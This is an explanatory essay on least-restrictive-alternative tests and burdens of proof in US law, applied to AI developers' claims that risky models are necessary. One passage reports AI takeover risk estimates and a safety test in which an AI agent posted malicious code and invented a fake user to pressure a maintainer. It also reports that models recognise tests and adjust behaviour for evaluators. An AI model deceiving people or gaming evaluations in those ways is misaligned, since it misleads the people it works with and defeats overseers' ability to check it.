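# Who must prove that safer alternatives fail: least-restrictive-alternative tests and AI developers' claims of necessity

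## What the test asks and what a burden of proof does

A least-restrictive-alternative test permits a measure only if no less restrictive measure would achieve the same goal as well. Courts in the United States, which also use the term "least restrictive means", apply it to some laws that limit speech or religious practice, and Maine has a version for people whom health officials want to isolate. When nobody can establish whether a milder measure would have worked, the burden of proof determines which side loses. Courts rely on the burden of proof in all kinds of lawsuits, including private ones, but they apply the test mainly to government actions. A similar comparison underlies the argument that the world needs advanced artificial intelligence (AI) despite its risks because nothing safer would do the same job, but it is much less clear who should have to prove what in that debate.

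Maine's rule decided a case in October 2014. The nurse Kaci Hickox had come home to Fort Kent after treating Ebola patients in Africa with Doctors Without Borders, and the state asked a court to limit her travel and her contact with other people. *Mayhew V. Hickox*, an account in the Maine Law Review, traces the requested limits to guidelines from the Centers for Disease Control. Governor Paul LePage spoke of his duty to protect both Hickox and "1.3 million Mainers" in a press release, *Judge Issues Order Regarding Ebola* (Maine Governor's Office, 2014). Under the statute, quoted in Bioethics Today's *Kaci Hickox*, a judge who finds a public health threat on clear and convincing evidence must order treatment or the "least restrictive measures necessary to effectively protect the public health". On 31 October Chief Judge LaVerdiere found that Hickox was not infectious and lifted most of the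 limits in his earlier, temporary order, but kept the monitoring of her health. He did not have to find the wider limits useless, because the state had "not met its burden at this time" to prove them necessary, as he wrote in a passage printed by Courthouse News.

Suppose a company trains an AI model more capable than any before it, accepting some chance that the model will help a criminal build a weapon or escape its makers' control. The people exposed to that risk never agreed to it. The company argues that the model will reduce some other danger, perhaps by speeding up medicine or by keeping a less careful rival from building such a model first. Unlike Maine, which restricted one person to protect many, the company exposes many people to one risk in order to reduce another. Both defences can still fail on the same unknown fact, which is whether something milder would have been enough.

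### The test in steps

Roy Spece, a law professor, traces the test to a simple moral idea. Government, as Spece (1988), in *The Most Effective or Least Restrictive Alternative*, puts it, should not inflict harm gratuitously, and a harm is gratuitous if the government could have reached its goal without it. A court applying the idea goes through four steps:

1. Someone shows that a measure burdens a protected interest. For Hickox this was her freedom of movement.
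2. Whoever defends the measure names the goal. Maine wanted to keep Ebola from spreading.
3. The court compares the measure with milder alternatives and asks whether any of them would achieve the goal as well. Here the alternative was monitoring.
4. If the comparison remains unproved, one side loses, and the burden of proof fixes which side.

Much depends on how the defender words its goal. If Maine had described its goal as keeping Hickox at home, no alternative could have achieved it. Under Spece's version of the test, the court accepts any legitimate purpose the state asserts and examines only the means. Applied to AI, this version would favor a company that gave its goal as "building the most capable model", since only building that model would achieve it. A company that gave its goal as curing a disease would face many more alternatives to its plan.

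Because an alternative must work "as well," in Spece's account the state need not accept one that is less effective or costs more. A critic must therefore do more than show that a gentler option exists. By the same reasoning, the state must take another course if it would achieve more of the goal with no greater harm to anyone's rights.

Any such comparison needs a baseline, the state of affairs to which one compares both the measure and its alternatives. Confining a nurse who has just left an Ebola ward might look prudent compared with taking no precautions. With active monitoring as the baseline, however, the state had to justify confinement only by the extra protection it would add, and it could not do so for a woman who was not infectious.

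### Two burdens and a standard of proof

In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Schaffer v. Weast* (2005), Justice Sandra Day O'Connor repeated a treatise's description of "burden of proof" as one of the slipperiest terms in law. It is slippery because it covers two duties. The burden of production is the duty to raise an issue or offer some evidence, so that the other side has to answer it. The burden of persuasion is the duty to convince the decision-maker, and whoever carries it loses if the evidence is missing or evenly balanced. The standard of proof is separate from both and sets how convincing the evidence must be.

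An invented example shows how the burden of production differs from the burden of persuasion. A town closes its swimming pond after two near-drownings, and a group of swimmers objects that a lifeguard would protect people just as well. The burden of production determines who must raise the lifeguard option and offer some reason to take it seriously. If the swimmers have that burden and don't raise the option, the judge never considers it. In this case they do raise it, with figures from a nearby town where rescues went well after it hired a lifeguard. The town that closed its pond responds with figures from another place where a lifeguard made no difference, and the judge finds the two possibilities equally likely. The burden of persuasion then decides the case. On the same evidence, the pond opens if the town had to prove that a lifeguard would not be enough, and stays closed if the swimmers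 had to prove that one would.

Suppose the town then finds another study, and the judge now thinks it 60 per cent likely that a lifeguard would not be enough. If the town has the burden of proof, it wins under the "more likely than not" standard, which lawyers call a preponderance of the evidence, but still loses if the law requires clear and convincing evidence, as it did in Hickox's case.

In *Schaffer*, shifting the burden of persuasion changed the hearing judge's ruling. Parents in Maryland challenged a school district's education plan for their disabled son and sought the cost of a private school. The judge thought the evidence was close, put the burden on the parents and ruled for the district. After a federal court held that the district carried the burden, the judge reconsidered, found the evidence in true "equipoise" and ruled for the parents. A federal appeals court put the burden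 back on the parents, and the U.S. Supreme Court upheld that decision. The majority remarked that very few cases are so evenly balanced.

That is probably right at the ordinary civil standard, but at a higher standard the burden decides many more cases. Courts attach no number to "clear and convincing", but 75 per cent will serve as an illustration. If *p* is the probability that the milder alternative would fail, and the town must prove failure, the town wins only when *p* is above 0.75. If the swimmers must prove success, they win only when *p* is below 0.25. For every value from 0.25 to 0.75, whoever has the burden loses. Under the ordinary standard, a preponderance of the evidence, the burden decides the case only when *p* is exactly 0.5. Who carries the burden therefore matters most where the evidence is thin and the standard is high.

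Preponderance of the evidence is the default standard of proof in American civil cases. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *E.M.D. Sales, Inc. v. Carrera* (2025), a dispute over overtime pay, Justice Brett Kavanaugh explained that this standard lets the parties share the risk of error roughly equally. Courts require stronger proof when a statute or the Constitution demands it, and sometimes when the government takes unusually coercive action against a person, such as revoking their citizenship.

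The burden of persuasion also has a default. It falls on the party who asks the court for something, which is why the Maryland parents lost. The exception most relevant to companies with secrets concerns facts that only the opponent knows. Spece relies on this exception to put the burden on the state, which usually has far better data about the alternatives. The majority in *Schaffer* accepted that school districts know more than parents but did not move the burden, because the law already gave parents the right to see the records and obtain an independent evaluation. Superior knowledge is therefore a reason to move the burden, but a weaker one when the other side can get the evidence.

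Congress can also specify in a law who bears the burden of proof. *Religious Freedom Restoration* (2015), the U.S. Code chapter that contains the 1993 act of that name, allows the federal government to substantially burden a person's religious practice only if it "demonstrates" that doing so furthers a compelling interest by the least restrictive means. The chapter defines "demonstrates" as both producing the evidence and persuading the court.

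### Levels of scrutiny

US courts apply this test only to some laws, depending on the level of scrutiny. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Upholds State Age-Verification Requirement for Certain Websites* (2025) describes the three levels that come up in free-speech cases. Under rational-basis review, a law need only be reasonably related to a legitimate interest. Under intermediate scrutiny, the government must prove that the law serves an important interest and is not substantially broader than necessary, but the law need not be the least restrictive means. Under strict scrutiny, the most demanding level, the government must prove that the law serves a compelling interest and, in most statements of the test, that it is the least restrictive means of doing so. Laws that single out speech for its subject or message usually trigger strict scrutiny, as do laws that classify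 people by race. Rules about the time, place or manner of speech normally get intermediate scrutiny.

The First Amendment Encyclopedia at MTSU, a university in Tennessee, summarises the test's less steady history in religion cases. In 1963 the Supreme Court began asking whether a state that burdened someone's faith could have achieved its aim in another way. In 1990 it stopped asking this about neutral laws that apply to everyone. Congress restored the test with the 1993 act, but four years later the Court held that the act could not bind the states. A substantial burden on religious practice still triggers the test for federal measures.

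The level of scrutiny can decide the case. In 2004 the Supreme Court applied strict scrutiny to a federal law on online pornography and left it blocked because filtering software seemed less restrictive. Challengers to a Texas age-verification law also proposed filters in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, decided in June 2025, but the majority applied intermediate scrutiny. Justice Clarence Thomas's opinion, reproduced on FindLaw, upholds the law even assuming that filters would work equally well or better.

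The justices also disagreed about how hard it is for a law to survive strict scrutiny. According to the official summary of the majority's reasoning, the test serves its purpose only if it is "almost always fatal in fact". Justice Elena Kagan, dissenting, called it "highly rigorous but not fatal". Anyone who wants to use the test for other purposes has to choose between these views, because a burden that nobody can meet amounts to a ban.

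Applying the test to AI developers would mean borrowing it from constitutional law, where the levels of scrutiny bind governments. A private company does not have to show a court a compelling interest to justify what it builds. The test would also have to measure exposure to risk instead of restriction, so the "less restrictive" alternative would become the less dangerous one.

### Safety and necessity in AI

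Frontier developers are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Some researchers fear that these models will lead to catastrophe. Paul Christiano voiced this fear on 9 November 2026, when he opened the Hinton Lectures, a Toronto series hosted by the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton. Christiano once led OpenAI's alignment research, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, and he now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*).

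The OpenAI board member opened by saying that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years", according to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026). By a takeover he meant that AI systems pursue their own goals and people can no more stop them than a private citizen could stop the US military. He put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development goes on as fast as possible. A week later, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reported that he put the risk for the coming year closer to 10 per cent than to 1, and that he spoke as a private citizen and not for the board.

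Part of his reasoning concerns training. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that Christiano and Hinton argue that developers reward models for scoring well rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the scoring. Christiano's example was a test by the UK AI Security Institute in which an agent running on Anthropic's model Claude posted malicious code on a public site, then invented a second user to persuade the human maintainer to accept it. The incident is evidence that such behaviour occurs, but the percentages are one informed person's judgement, and there is no record of past takeovers to check them against.

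Someone who makes a necessity claim defends a risky course on the ground that no safer course would achieve its goal. A safer path is any proposed way to reach the goal of AI development with less risk, such as specialised systems, slower development or an agreement between competitors. Constantin reports one such proposal from Christiano, that developers should stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect those algorithms from theft. He expects this to take at least several months and possibly six to twelve, and conceded that few people share his view. A developer might reply that rivals would use those months to catch up. Christiano argues that rivals can steal the improvements anyway, and could then race ahead just when careful developers wanted to slow down. If a neutral judge found the two predictions equally likely, the result would depend on who bore the burden of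 persuasion, as it did at the pond.

Developers can offer two easily confused kinds of evidence in their defence. A safety showing is evidence that a system's risks are below an acceptable level, while a necessity showing is evidence that safer paths would not achieve the goal. A developer might build a general-purpose model to design vaccines and show that it passes every reasonable safety threshold. If a narrow program that can do nothing else would design them equally well, the developer has made a safety showing but would fail a necessity showing. Conversely, a developer might prove that only a very powerful model could defend the power grid against some new form of attack, yet have no good evidence that it can control the model.

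The two showings also depend on different facts. To show that a model is safe, a developer tests it. Christiano stressed in Toronto that systems can recognise when they are being tested and, as Gibbs reports him saying, already adjust their behaviour to suit the evaluator. Better tests would help with that problem, but they would not provide the kind of facts a necessity showing depends on, such as what a competitor would do during a six-month pause or how far narrow programs could get with the same money.

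## How the US government failed to prove that internet filters were worse

For ten years the US government tried and failed to prove, in effect, that a law on online pornography was necessary. Congress passed the Child Online Protection Act (COPA) in 1998 to keep commercial sexual material on the web away from children under 17. Civil-liberties groups and web publishers argued that filtering software could do the same job without threatening anyone with prison. Filters were already on sale, so experts could test them, and the court records show which evidence mattered and which side it helped.

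COPA made it a crime to knowingly post, for commercial purposes, web content that was "harmful to minors". The penalty was a fine of up to $50,000 and up to six months in prison. Congress defined such content as material that appeals to a sexual interest, is patently offensive for minors and has no serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value for them. Adults have a constitutional right to see some of it. A publisher could avoid conviction by showing that the site had asked for a credit card, an adult identification number or some other reasonable proof of age. But this was an affirmative defence, so the publisher had to prove it after being charged.

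The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and others sued the day after COPA became law. The plaintiffs included the online magazine Salon, a condom shop, a sex-education site for teenagers and a Philadelphia gay newspaper, but no commercial pornographers (Reed, 2007, *American Civil Liberties Union v. Gonzales*). The main alternative they proposed was the filter, a program that runs on a family's computer or its internet provider's servers. It checks each requested page against lists of forbidden and approved addresses, and newer products also analyse the page's words and links. Parents can adjust a filter to a child's age, and adults can switch it off.

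Lowell Reed, the federal trial judge in Philadelphia, blocked the law in February 1999 while the case continued. The parties then spent more than five years on appeal, partly over a separate dispute about whose community standards should decide what is harmful.

### Less effective, not merely flawed

In *Ashcroft v. American Civil Liberties Union* (2004), the Supreme Court voted five to four to keep COPA blocked. Strict scrutiny applied because COPA restricted speech based on its content. Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote for the majority that the government had to show that filters would be less effective than COPA. Its burden was "not merely to show that a proposed less restrictive alternative has some flaws", and evidence that COPA would do some good was not enough either. The challengers did not have to offer evidence that filters worked better.

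The rule settled this stage of the dispute before trial. Someone who asks a court to block a law that early must normally show that they will probably win. Kennedy reasoned that the government would carry the burden of proof at trial, so the court should treat the challengers as likely to win unless the government could already show that filters were worse. The government could not show this, because Judge Reed had noted in 1999 that he had no evidence of how often filters blocked too much or too little, and the lack of evidence counted against the government.

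Kennedy considered *United States v. Playboy Entertainment Group* (2000) the closest precedent. It concerned a federal law that confined sexually explicit cable channels to hours when children were unlikely to be watching, although parents could already choose to have the channels blocked in their own homes. The government lost because the record was "silent as to the comparative effectiveness of the two alternatives". The justices also refused to presume that parents who knew about blocking would fail to use it.

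By 2004 there was some evidence in COPA's case, and most of it favoured filters. One witness had estimated that 40 per cent of the harmful material came from abroad. COPA would not apply to that material, but a filter could still block it. Kennedy added that American publishers could move overseas and that some minors had their own credit cards. In COPA, Congress had also set up a commission to compare ways of protecting children. In October 2000 the commission gave filters on a provider's server an effectiveness score of 7.4 and filters on a home computer 6.5, compared with 5.9 for adult identification services and 5.5 for credit-card checks.

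Those scores are a panel's ratings, and the home filter beat the identification service by only 0.6, so they would be rather weak proof that filters were better. But the challengers did not need such proof, because it was the government that needed evidence that filters were worse. Its own commission had rated both kinds of filter above both kinds of age check.

### The dispute over the baseline

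Justice Stephen Breyer, dissenting with two colleagues, accepted strict scrutiny and the burden of proof it places on the government, but he objected to treating filters as an alternative to COPA. Filters were already on the market when Congress passed the law, he pointed out, and children were seeing pornography anyway. Because filters were part of the status quo, he argued, proposing them meant proposing to do nothing, which is always less restrictive than a new law. Breyer wanted to compare a world with filters alone to a world with both filters and age checks.

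COPA compared well with filters. Breyer argued that filters let some pornography through and cost about $40, which not every family could spare. They also depended on parents to supervise, although at least five million children were alone at home at some point each week. Filters blocked harmless pages too, and the ACLU itself had once complained to Congress that some cut off information on the Quakers and the AIDS Quilt. Age checks cost a site up to 20 cents per stored card number, or a user less than $20 a year. Breyer wrote that even if 40 per cent of pornography was foreign, the law would make a difference to the other 60 per cent.

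Kennedy replied that if a court asked only whether a law adds to the protections already in place, it could justify any restriction on speech, because nearly any restriction adds something. He also denied that the alternative was to do nothing, since Congress could give schools and libraries strong incentives to use filters, encourage companies to improve them and promote their use by parents. Breyer thought this reasoning could defeat any law, since a judge can always imagine "magic solutions" given enough money. He said his own approach would not uphold every law, because a court would still have to weigh the burden on speech and any practical alternatives.

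Suppose, for illustration, that filters, as families now use them, keep 50 of every 100 children from seeing pornography. Adding age checks would raise the number to 60, while a public campaign to promote filters would raise it to 65. Breyer starts by comparing 50 with 60, which favours the law, and would consider the 65 only if the campaign were a practical option. Kennedy compares 60 with 65, so the law fails. Neither considers combining the campaign with age checks, which might protect 70 children. The government raised that possibility four years later.

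Including the milder measure in the baseline had hurt Maine in the Hickox case, but here it helped the government, because age checks could plausibly add something to filters. Anyone who compares advanced AI with safer paths must also decide whether to include the milder measure in the baseline. They can treat today's specialised systems as part of a status quo that has left many diseases uncured, or as the starting point for a much better-funded alternative.

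### Why the Court wanted newer facts

In 2004 the Supreme Court sent the case back to Judge Reed for a full trial, partly because the evidence was out of date. The number of internet hosts had grown from 36.7 million in July 1998 to 233.1 million in January 2004, and better filters might have appeared. Congress had also passed two laws that might count as less restrictive alternatives, one banning misleading domain names and the other creating a "Dot Kids" domain for young children.

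Kennedy also compared the harm from two possible mistakes. If the justices wrongly let the law take effect, publishers might censor themselves rather than risk prosecution. If they wrongly kept it blocked, prosecutors could still use existing obscenity laws in the meantime. The second mistake seemed less harmful, so the law stayed blocked while the parties gathered evidence.

Breyer wondered what the new evidence could be, since he had found no offer from either side to present any. The majority still allowed the government to win at trial if it presented stronger evidence. Such a ruling is provisional because it depends on how well the alternative works at the time. If filters had failed to keep up with changes in the web by 2006, the government would have had a stronger case without any change in the law.

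### The trial of 2006

To produce new evidence, the government commissioned a study from Philip Stark, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, and the Justice Department subpoenaed search engines and internet providers for the data. The Associated Press reported during the trial that Google had refused to supply a million search queries and a million web addresses, citing trade secrets, and that a judge had cut the request down. Stark estimated that about 1 per cent of the sites in the Google and Microsoft indexes were sexually explicit. He and Paul Mewett, another government expert, also studied how much of that material various filters would block.

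Their results varied widely with the sample. The table uses figures from Reed's ruling. COPA did not apply to foreign sites, so it could have covered at most the share of explicit pages that were on American sites.

| Source of the explicit pages | Share on American sites | Share that the filters blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Random pages from search-engine indexes | 44 to 56% | 40 to 91% |
| Results of randomly chosen searches | 88% | 57 to 94% |
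| Results of the most popular searches | 87% | 87 to 99% |

For randomly chosen searches, the weaker filters blocked less than COPA could in theory have covered. Reed, however, set aside the figures on foreign pages in search results because he thought samples from the indexes showed more accurately how many explicit sites were foreign. He put the share at about half. He also noted that children are most likely to find the popular sites, and he emphasised how well filters handled popular content. But popularity ought to matter in judging COPA's coverage too, and Stark had agreed with the government that the most popular explicit sites were American, so the government had a better argument on this point than Reed allowed.

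But a site within COPA's reach would not necessarily keep children out. Reed remarked that no one had shown how effective COPA would be, and he gave reasons for doubt. He found no product that could reliably verify a visitor's age online. The government itself claimed that about 22 per cent of minors aged 12 to 17 had access to ordinary payment cards, and the challengers put the figure for all minors at about half. Publishers were also leaving the United States, whose share of free adult sites fell from 60 per cent in 2001 to 42 per cent in 2006.

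It also seemed doubtful that the government would enforce COPA. From 2000 to 2005, it brought fewer than 20 obscenity prosecutions that did not include related charges involving minors. Shortly before COPA became law, the Justice Department warned Congress that enforcing it could draw investigators away from more serious cases, and that the law's effect on what children saw was uncertain.

Reed found that filters generally block about 95 per cent of sexually explicit material, a figure he took from Lorrie Cranor, a Carnegie Mellon computer scientist who testified for the challengers. No filter did that well on the random index pages in the government's study, where the best, AOL's, blocked 91 per cent. Other tests came closer to Cranor's figure. In a *Consumer Reports* review, for instance, the least effective product blocked 88 per cent of pornography.

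Filters also blocked pages that were not explicit. In the test on popular searches, AOL's filter blocked nearly 20 per cent of these pages. Reed distrusted this result because Mewett had not always been able to limit the filters to sexual material. He also considered such errors less important than failures to block explicit pages, since parents can add a wrongly blocked site to the approved list.

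The government's description of its goal also helped its case. Filters can block email, chat and file-sharing, none of which COPA covered. Reed accepted that the goal was to protect children on the web, so he did not count this broader coverage in filters' favor.

Reed still blocked COPA permanently in March 2007, in part because the government had not shown that filters were less effective. It needed to estimate how effective filters were and show that its own law was more effective, but it had produced only the estimate for filters. A developer that had to prove that safer paths would fail would also need both estimates, including one for a system it had not yet built.

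### Belt and suspenders

The government appealed to the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Philadelphia. According to the Third Circuit's *American Civil Liberties Union v. Mukasey* (2008), the government no longer disputed Reed's factual findings. It argued, as Breyer had, that filters were part of the status quo. The judges answered that the Supreme Court had rejected this argument in 2004.

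At the hearing the government emphasized a study in which only 54 per cent of parents used filters. This was a serious objection, because if filters block 95 per cent of pornography in those homes and the other homes have no protection, filters block about 51 per cent overall. That is close to the half of explicit sites that COPA could have reached if every American site had obeyed the law and every age check had worked.

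The judges replied that the use of filters had risen by 65 per cent in four years. They added that parents without filters mostly trusted their children and saw no need to block anything. The proposed alternative also included government promotion of filters, which might have raised their use further. Even if the rough calculation is right and the two measures were about equally effective, the government would still lose, because it had to prove that filters were less effective.

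The government's lawyers then argued that Congress could use both in a "belt-and-suspenders" approach, with filters as the belt and COPA as the suspenders. The Third Circuit agreed with the challengers that if the belt works at least as well, the government cannot prosecute people for going without suspenders. Using both may well protect more children than using either alone. But as the courts applied the test, the milder measure only had to match the harsher one, not the combination, so the rule gives up some protection for the sake of free speech.

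The Third Circuit also found COPA too vague and too broad, so it would have struck down the law even if the government had won the argument about filters. In January 2009 the Supreme Court declined to hear another appeal, and COPA never took effect.

### The same filters under a milder test

Texas faced the same proposed alternative sixteen years later and won. Its 2023 law applies to commercial websites where more than a third of the content is sexual material harmful to minors. These sites must check that visitors are at least 18, using government identification or records of transactions such as a mortgage. Violators risk penalties of up to $10,000 a day. At least 21 other states had similar laws.

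The trial judge applied strict scrutiny and blocked the Texas law, because parents could use filters instead and the state had not shown that the law was the least restrictive means. A federal appeals court applied rational-basis review and lifted the block. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* the Supreme Court applied intermediate scrutiny, under which the availability of filters did not invalidate the law.

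Justice Clarence Thomas, who had joined Kennedy's opinion in 2004, now wrote for the majority. He reasoned that because states may keep such material from children, they may also require proof of age, as they do for alcohol and fireworks, and that this burdened adults only incidentally. He said COPA differed because it banned publication and offered age checks only as a defence after prosecution.

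Texas still had to show that it would achieve its aim less effectively without the law. This requirement is close to the question Breyer wanted to ask about COPA. The baseline is the status quo, so a law can meet the requirement by adding something to the filters families already have.

Justice Elena Kagan and two other justices would have kept strict scrutiny, which the Court had applied to four similar laws, including COPA and the cable law in *Playboy*. Kagan accused the majority of picking a standard to suit the result it wanted. She conceded that Texas might also win under strict scrutiny, because it is hard to keep minors away from anything on the internet. But she thought that if another method would protect children equally well and interfere less with adults, Texas should have to adopt it or give a good reason for refusing.

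The majority also relied on how much the internet had changed. In 1999 two in five American households had internet access, while 95 per cent of teenagers had access to a smartphone by 2024. Kagan thought such changes might help a state meet its burden but were no reason to lighten it. Her view is consistent with the Court's 2004 decision, which asked for newer facts but left the test unchanged. A comment in the Harvard Law Review, *Constitutional Law Leading Case*, concludes that the majority departed from clear precedent, but predicts a limited effect because no other kind of content is protected for adults and unprotected for minors.

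The government still carries the burden where strict scrutiny applies. The Supreme Court's *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026) concerned a Colorado ban on "conversion therapy", treatment meant to change a young person's sexual orientation or gender identity. Kaley Chiles, a licensed counsellor who uses only talk therapy, argued that the ban restricted her speech. The lower courts had applied rational-basis review and let Colorado enforce the ban.

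Eight of the nine justices disagreed, Howe (2026) reports in *Supreme Court sides with therapist in challenge to Colorado’s ban*. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that the ban, as applied to Chiles, discriminated based on viewpoint, so Colorado had to show that it was narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, the only dissenter, thought that the state was regulating medical treatment and did not need to meet a stricter standard. The majority hinted strongly that the ban would fail, but it did not apply the test and sent the case back to the lower courts.

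## Who has to name the alternatives, and how many must be ruled out

If the lower courts apply strict scrutiny to Colorado's conversion-therapy ban, the state will have to show that milder measures would protect young people less effectively. It can gather evidence about only a few such measures, although "least restrictive", read literally, covers every conceivable one.

Justice Breyer had this difficulty in mind when he complained of "magic solutions" in *Ashcroft v. ACLU*. Justice Harry Blackmun had raised it in 1979, in a case about how many signatures a new party needed to get on the ballot in Chicago. He said a judge would have to be rather unimaginative not to think of something slightly less restrictive in almost any case, and so find a reason to strike down the law. Blackmun agreed that the Illinois rule was unconstitutional, but it bothered him that a judge could use the test against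 nearly any law.

Several federal appeals courts require the government to rule out only the alternatives that the challenger proposes. Judge Ebel (2011) explained why for the Tenth Circuit in *United States of America v. Samuel Ray Wilgus*. Taken literally, he wrote, the test would make the government prove that nobody could ever devise a better rule. He therefore left it to the challenger to propose alternatives. The government must refute those proposals and support its own measure, both with evidence in the court record, and judges should consider only what the parties have proposed. Ebel cited other appeals courts that had taken this approach to prisoners' religious claims, including one that called the duty to refute every conceivable option a "herculean burden".

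Under this split, the challenger has the burden of production on alternatives, and the government keeps the burden of persuasion. The town that closed its pond would have to answer the swimmers' lifeguard proposal, but it need not address life jackets or shorter opening hours until someone raises them.

### Eagle feathers and a missing number

Congress has made it a crime to possess eagle feathers without a permit, but it allows permits for "the religious purposes of Indian tribes". The Interior Department gives these only to members of federally recognised tribes. In June 1998 the Utah Highway Patrol stopped a truck and found 137 feathers belonging to a passenger, Samuel Wilgus. He had grown up Baptist, taken up a Native American faith and received feathers as gifts from tribal members. He pleaded guilty to two misdemeanours but kept the right to appeal, and later relied on the Religious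 Freedom Restoration Act.

In 2002 the Tenth Circuit accepted that the government had two compelling goals, protecting eagles and preserving Native American culture. It sent the case back for evidence on whether a less restrictive rule would serve them. Wilgus wanted tribal members to be free to give feathers to sincere believers outside the tribes. The trial court thought nobody could enforce such a rule and preferred its own idea of letting every sincere follower of a Native American religion apply for a permit.

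The government replied that there were not enough eagles. A federal repository in Colorado collects dead birds and distributes them to permit holders. In 2004 it received 1,647 eagles and 1,822 requests, and applicants waited two and a half years for a whole bald eagle and up to four and a half for a young golden eagle. The government also predicted that outsiders would flood the system with requests. Its expert estimated from survey data that about a third of the people who claim a Native American religion have no Native American ancestry. But the surveys weren't designed to answer that question, and another government witness admitted that no one had studied the question reliably.

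The trial court ruled for Wilgus in 2009. It called the predicted flood speculative and acknowledged that opening up the permits would be an "experiment" with unforeseeable risks, but held that the act required it.

Ebel and his two colleagues reversed that decision on much the same facts. They had no better estimate of demand, but they thought it safe to infer that some new applicants would appear, since Wilgus and two former co-defendants would have applied, and that each new applicant would lengthen the wait for tribal members. The trial court had wanted to know how much longer the wait would be, while the appeals court needed to know only that it would grow. Both courts put the burden of persuasion on the government, so the split burden did not settle how much evidence was enough.

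The case did not fit the rule that Ebel had just laid down, because the alternative that won at trial had come from the court and not from Wilgus. Ebel conceded this in a footnote but examined the alternative anyway because Wilgus's own arguments were so unfocused. Wilgus had also suggested an amnesty that would increase the supply of feathers by letting people hand in those they held illegally. Ebel thought this might be a laudable idea, but he set it aside without asking the government to refute it, because the record contained no evidence that it would work. In practice, then, a challenger has to bring some evidence as well as an idea. Under the same rule, a critic of an AI developer who proposed "specialised systems" would have to offer some evidence that they would work before the developer had to refute the proposal.

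### Whether officials must have looked for themselves

The Eleventh Circuit's *United States v. Patrick M. O'Neill* (2022) follows the same split. O'Neill and six other religious opponents of nuclear weapons broke into the Kings Bay naval base at night, cut a fence, poured human blood on doors and damaged a missile display with hammers and a grinder. O'Neill argued that prosecution was not the least restrictive means of protecting the base, because the Navy could have set aside an area for "symbolic denuclearization", for example by letting the protesters deface replica missiles that were due for repainting. He also argued that the government had to propose alternatives itself and show that it had considered them.

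The judges held that the government had to do neither. It only had to refute what O'Neill proposed, and they thought it had, because a permitted protest in a marked area was a different religious act from the break-in he wanted the court to protect, and because the protesters would still be damaging government property. An alternative therefore has to relieve the burden on what the person actually does as well as serve the government's goal.

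Other courts have asked more of officials. In *Warsoldier v. Woodford*, a 2005 prison case, the Ninth Circuit wanted evidence that the government had "actually considered and rejected the efficacy of less restrictive measures". The lawyer Brian Wolfman (2014), in *Brief of Amici Curiae International Center for Advocates Against Discrimination*, asked the Supreme Court to hold the Eleventh Circuit to that rule in *Knight v. Thompson*, where Alabama prisoners wanted to wear their hair long for religious reasons. About 38 states and the federal prison system allowed long hair. By Wolfman's account, Alabama conceded that its officials had never reviewed those policies, and its own expert had not known of them. The Eleventh Circuit still agreed with the trial court that the alternatives were "beside the point" and upheld the ban.

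Wolfman, writing for Sikh and human-rights groups that wanted the ruling overturned, counted seven appeals courts on the other side. This is an advocate's count, but the courts do disagree. In *O'Neill*, the Eleventh Circuit rejected the *Warsoldier* rule in almost the same words the Ninth Circuit had used to state it.

Each rule has a fair argument behind it. Officials usually know far more about the options than a prisoner does, and if they don't have to consider alternatives until someone sues, they may impose a harsh measure for years without asking whether they need it. But a measure can be the mildest one that works even if the officials who chose it never compared it with anything. Congress told the government to demonstrate that a burden *is* the least restrictive means, which depends on the measure itself, not on how officials chose it. A court that looks only at their deliberations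 might strike down a necessary measure because they were poorly documented.

The U.S. Supreme Court made the challenger's task easier in a similar case, *Holt v. Hobbs* (2015). Gregory Holt, a Muslim prisoner in Arkansas, wanted to grow a half-inch beard. The prison allowed quarter-inch beards, but only for men with skin conditions. Two officials testified that a prisoner could hide contraband in a beard that length, though neither knew of anyone who had, and both agreed that a prisoner could use his hair or clothes instead. The warden added that a prisoner could shave to disguise himself. Holt had a short beard at the hearing, and the magistrate judge told him it was "almost preposterous" to think he could hide anything in it. The magistrate still recommended dismissing the case, out of deference to the prison, and two higher courts agreed.

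All nine justices sided with Holt. Arkansas had not shown that guards could not search the beard, or that the prison could not photograph him with and without it, as other prisons did. Most states and the federal government allowed half-inch beards. According to the official summary of the opinion, a prison faced with that evidence must at least give persuasive reasons for taking a different course.

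Holt began the case without a lawyer and could hardly have commissioned a study of contraband, but he could point to what other prisons did. A practice already in use elsewhere provides both an alternative and some evidence that it works. Wilgus's amnesty had no such evidence behind it. The justices did not need to decide whether officials must consider alternatives in advance. After *Holt*, officials who never looked at other prisons can still win in the Eleventh Circuit, but they have to explain why their policy differs once a prisoner points to those prisons.

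In *McCullen v. Coakley* (2014), the Supreme Court had come closer to requiring officials to look for alternatives themselves, even under intermediate scrutiny. Massachusetts had made it a crime for most people to stand on a public way or sidewalk within 35 feet of an abortion clinic's entrance. Eleanor McCullen, who wanted to talk quietly to women on their way in, challenged the law. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the state had to show that measures burdening substantially less speech would fail, not just that its chosen law was easier to enforce. Massachusetts said it had tried milder laws, but it could not name a single prosecution under them in at least 17 years, and it had not shown that it had considered methods that worked in other places.

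*McCullen* suggests that one way to prove an alternative fails is to try it in earnest and record the results. The Court has not always required this. In 2025 it upheld the Texas age-verification law under the same level of scrutiny, although parents could use filters instead.

### When Congress asks for a written finding

Congress sometimes requires an official to name the alternatives before anyone sues. Under section 3252 of title 10 of the U.S. Code, the Secretary of Defense may exclude a supplier from national-security computer systems as a "supply chain risk". The secretary must first determine in writing that "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available". The notice to Congress must discuss which measures the secretary considered and why they were not reasonably available.

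Secretary Pete Hegseth used the statute against Anthropic in March 2026. The company had refused to let his department, which the administration calls the Department of War, use its model Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Hegseth had repeated the statute's words without giving reasons. A government lawyer conceded at a hearing that six identical notices to congressional committees did not discuss milder measures, according to S&P Global's *Judge signals skepticism of Anthropic blacklisting by Pentagon*.

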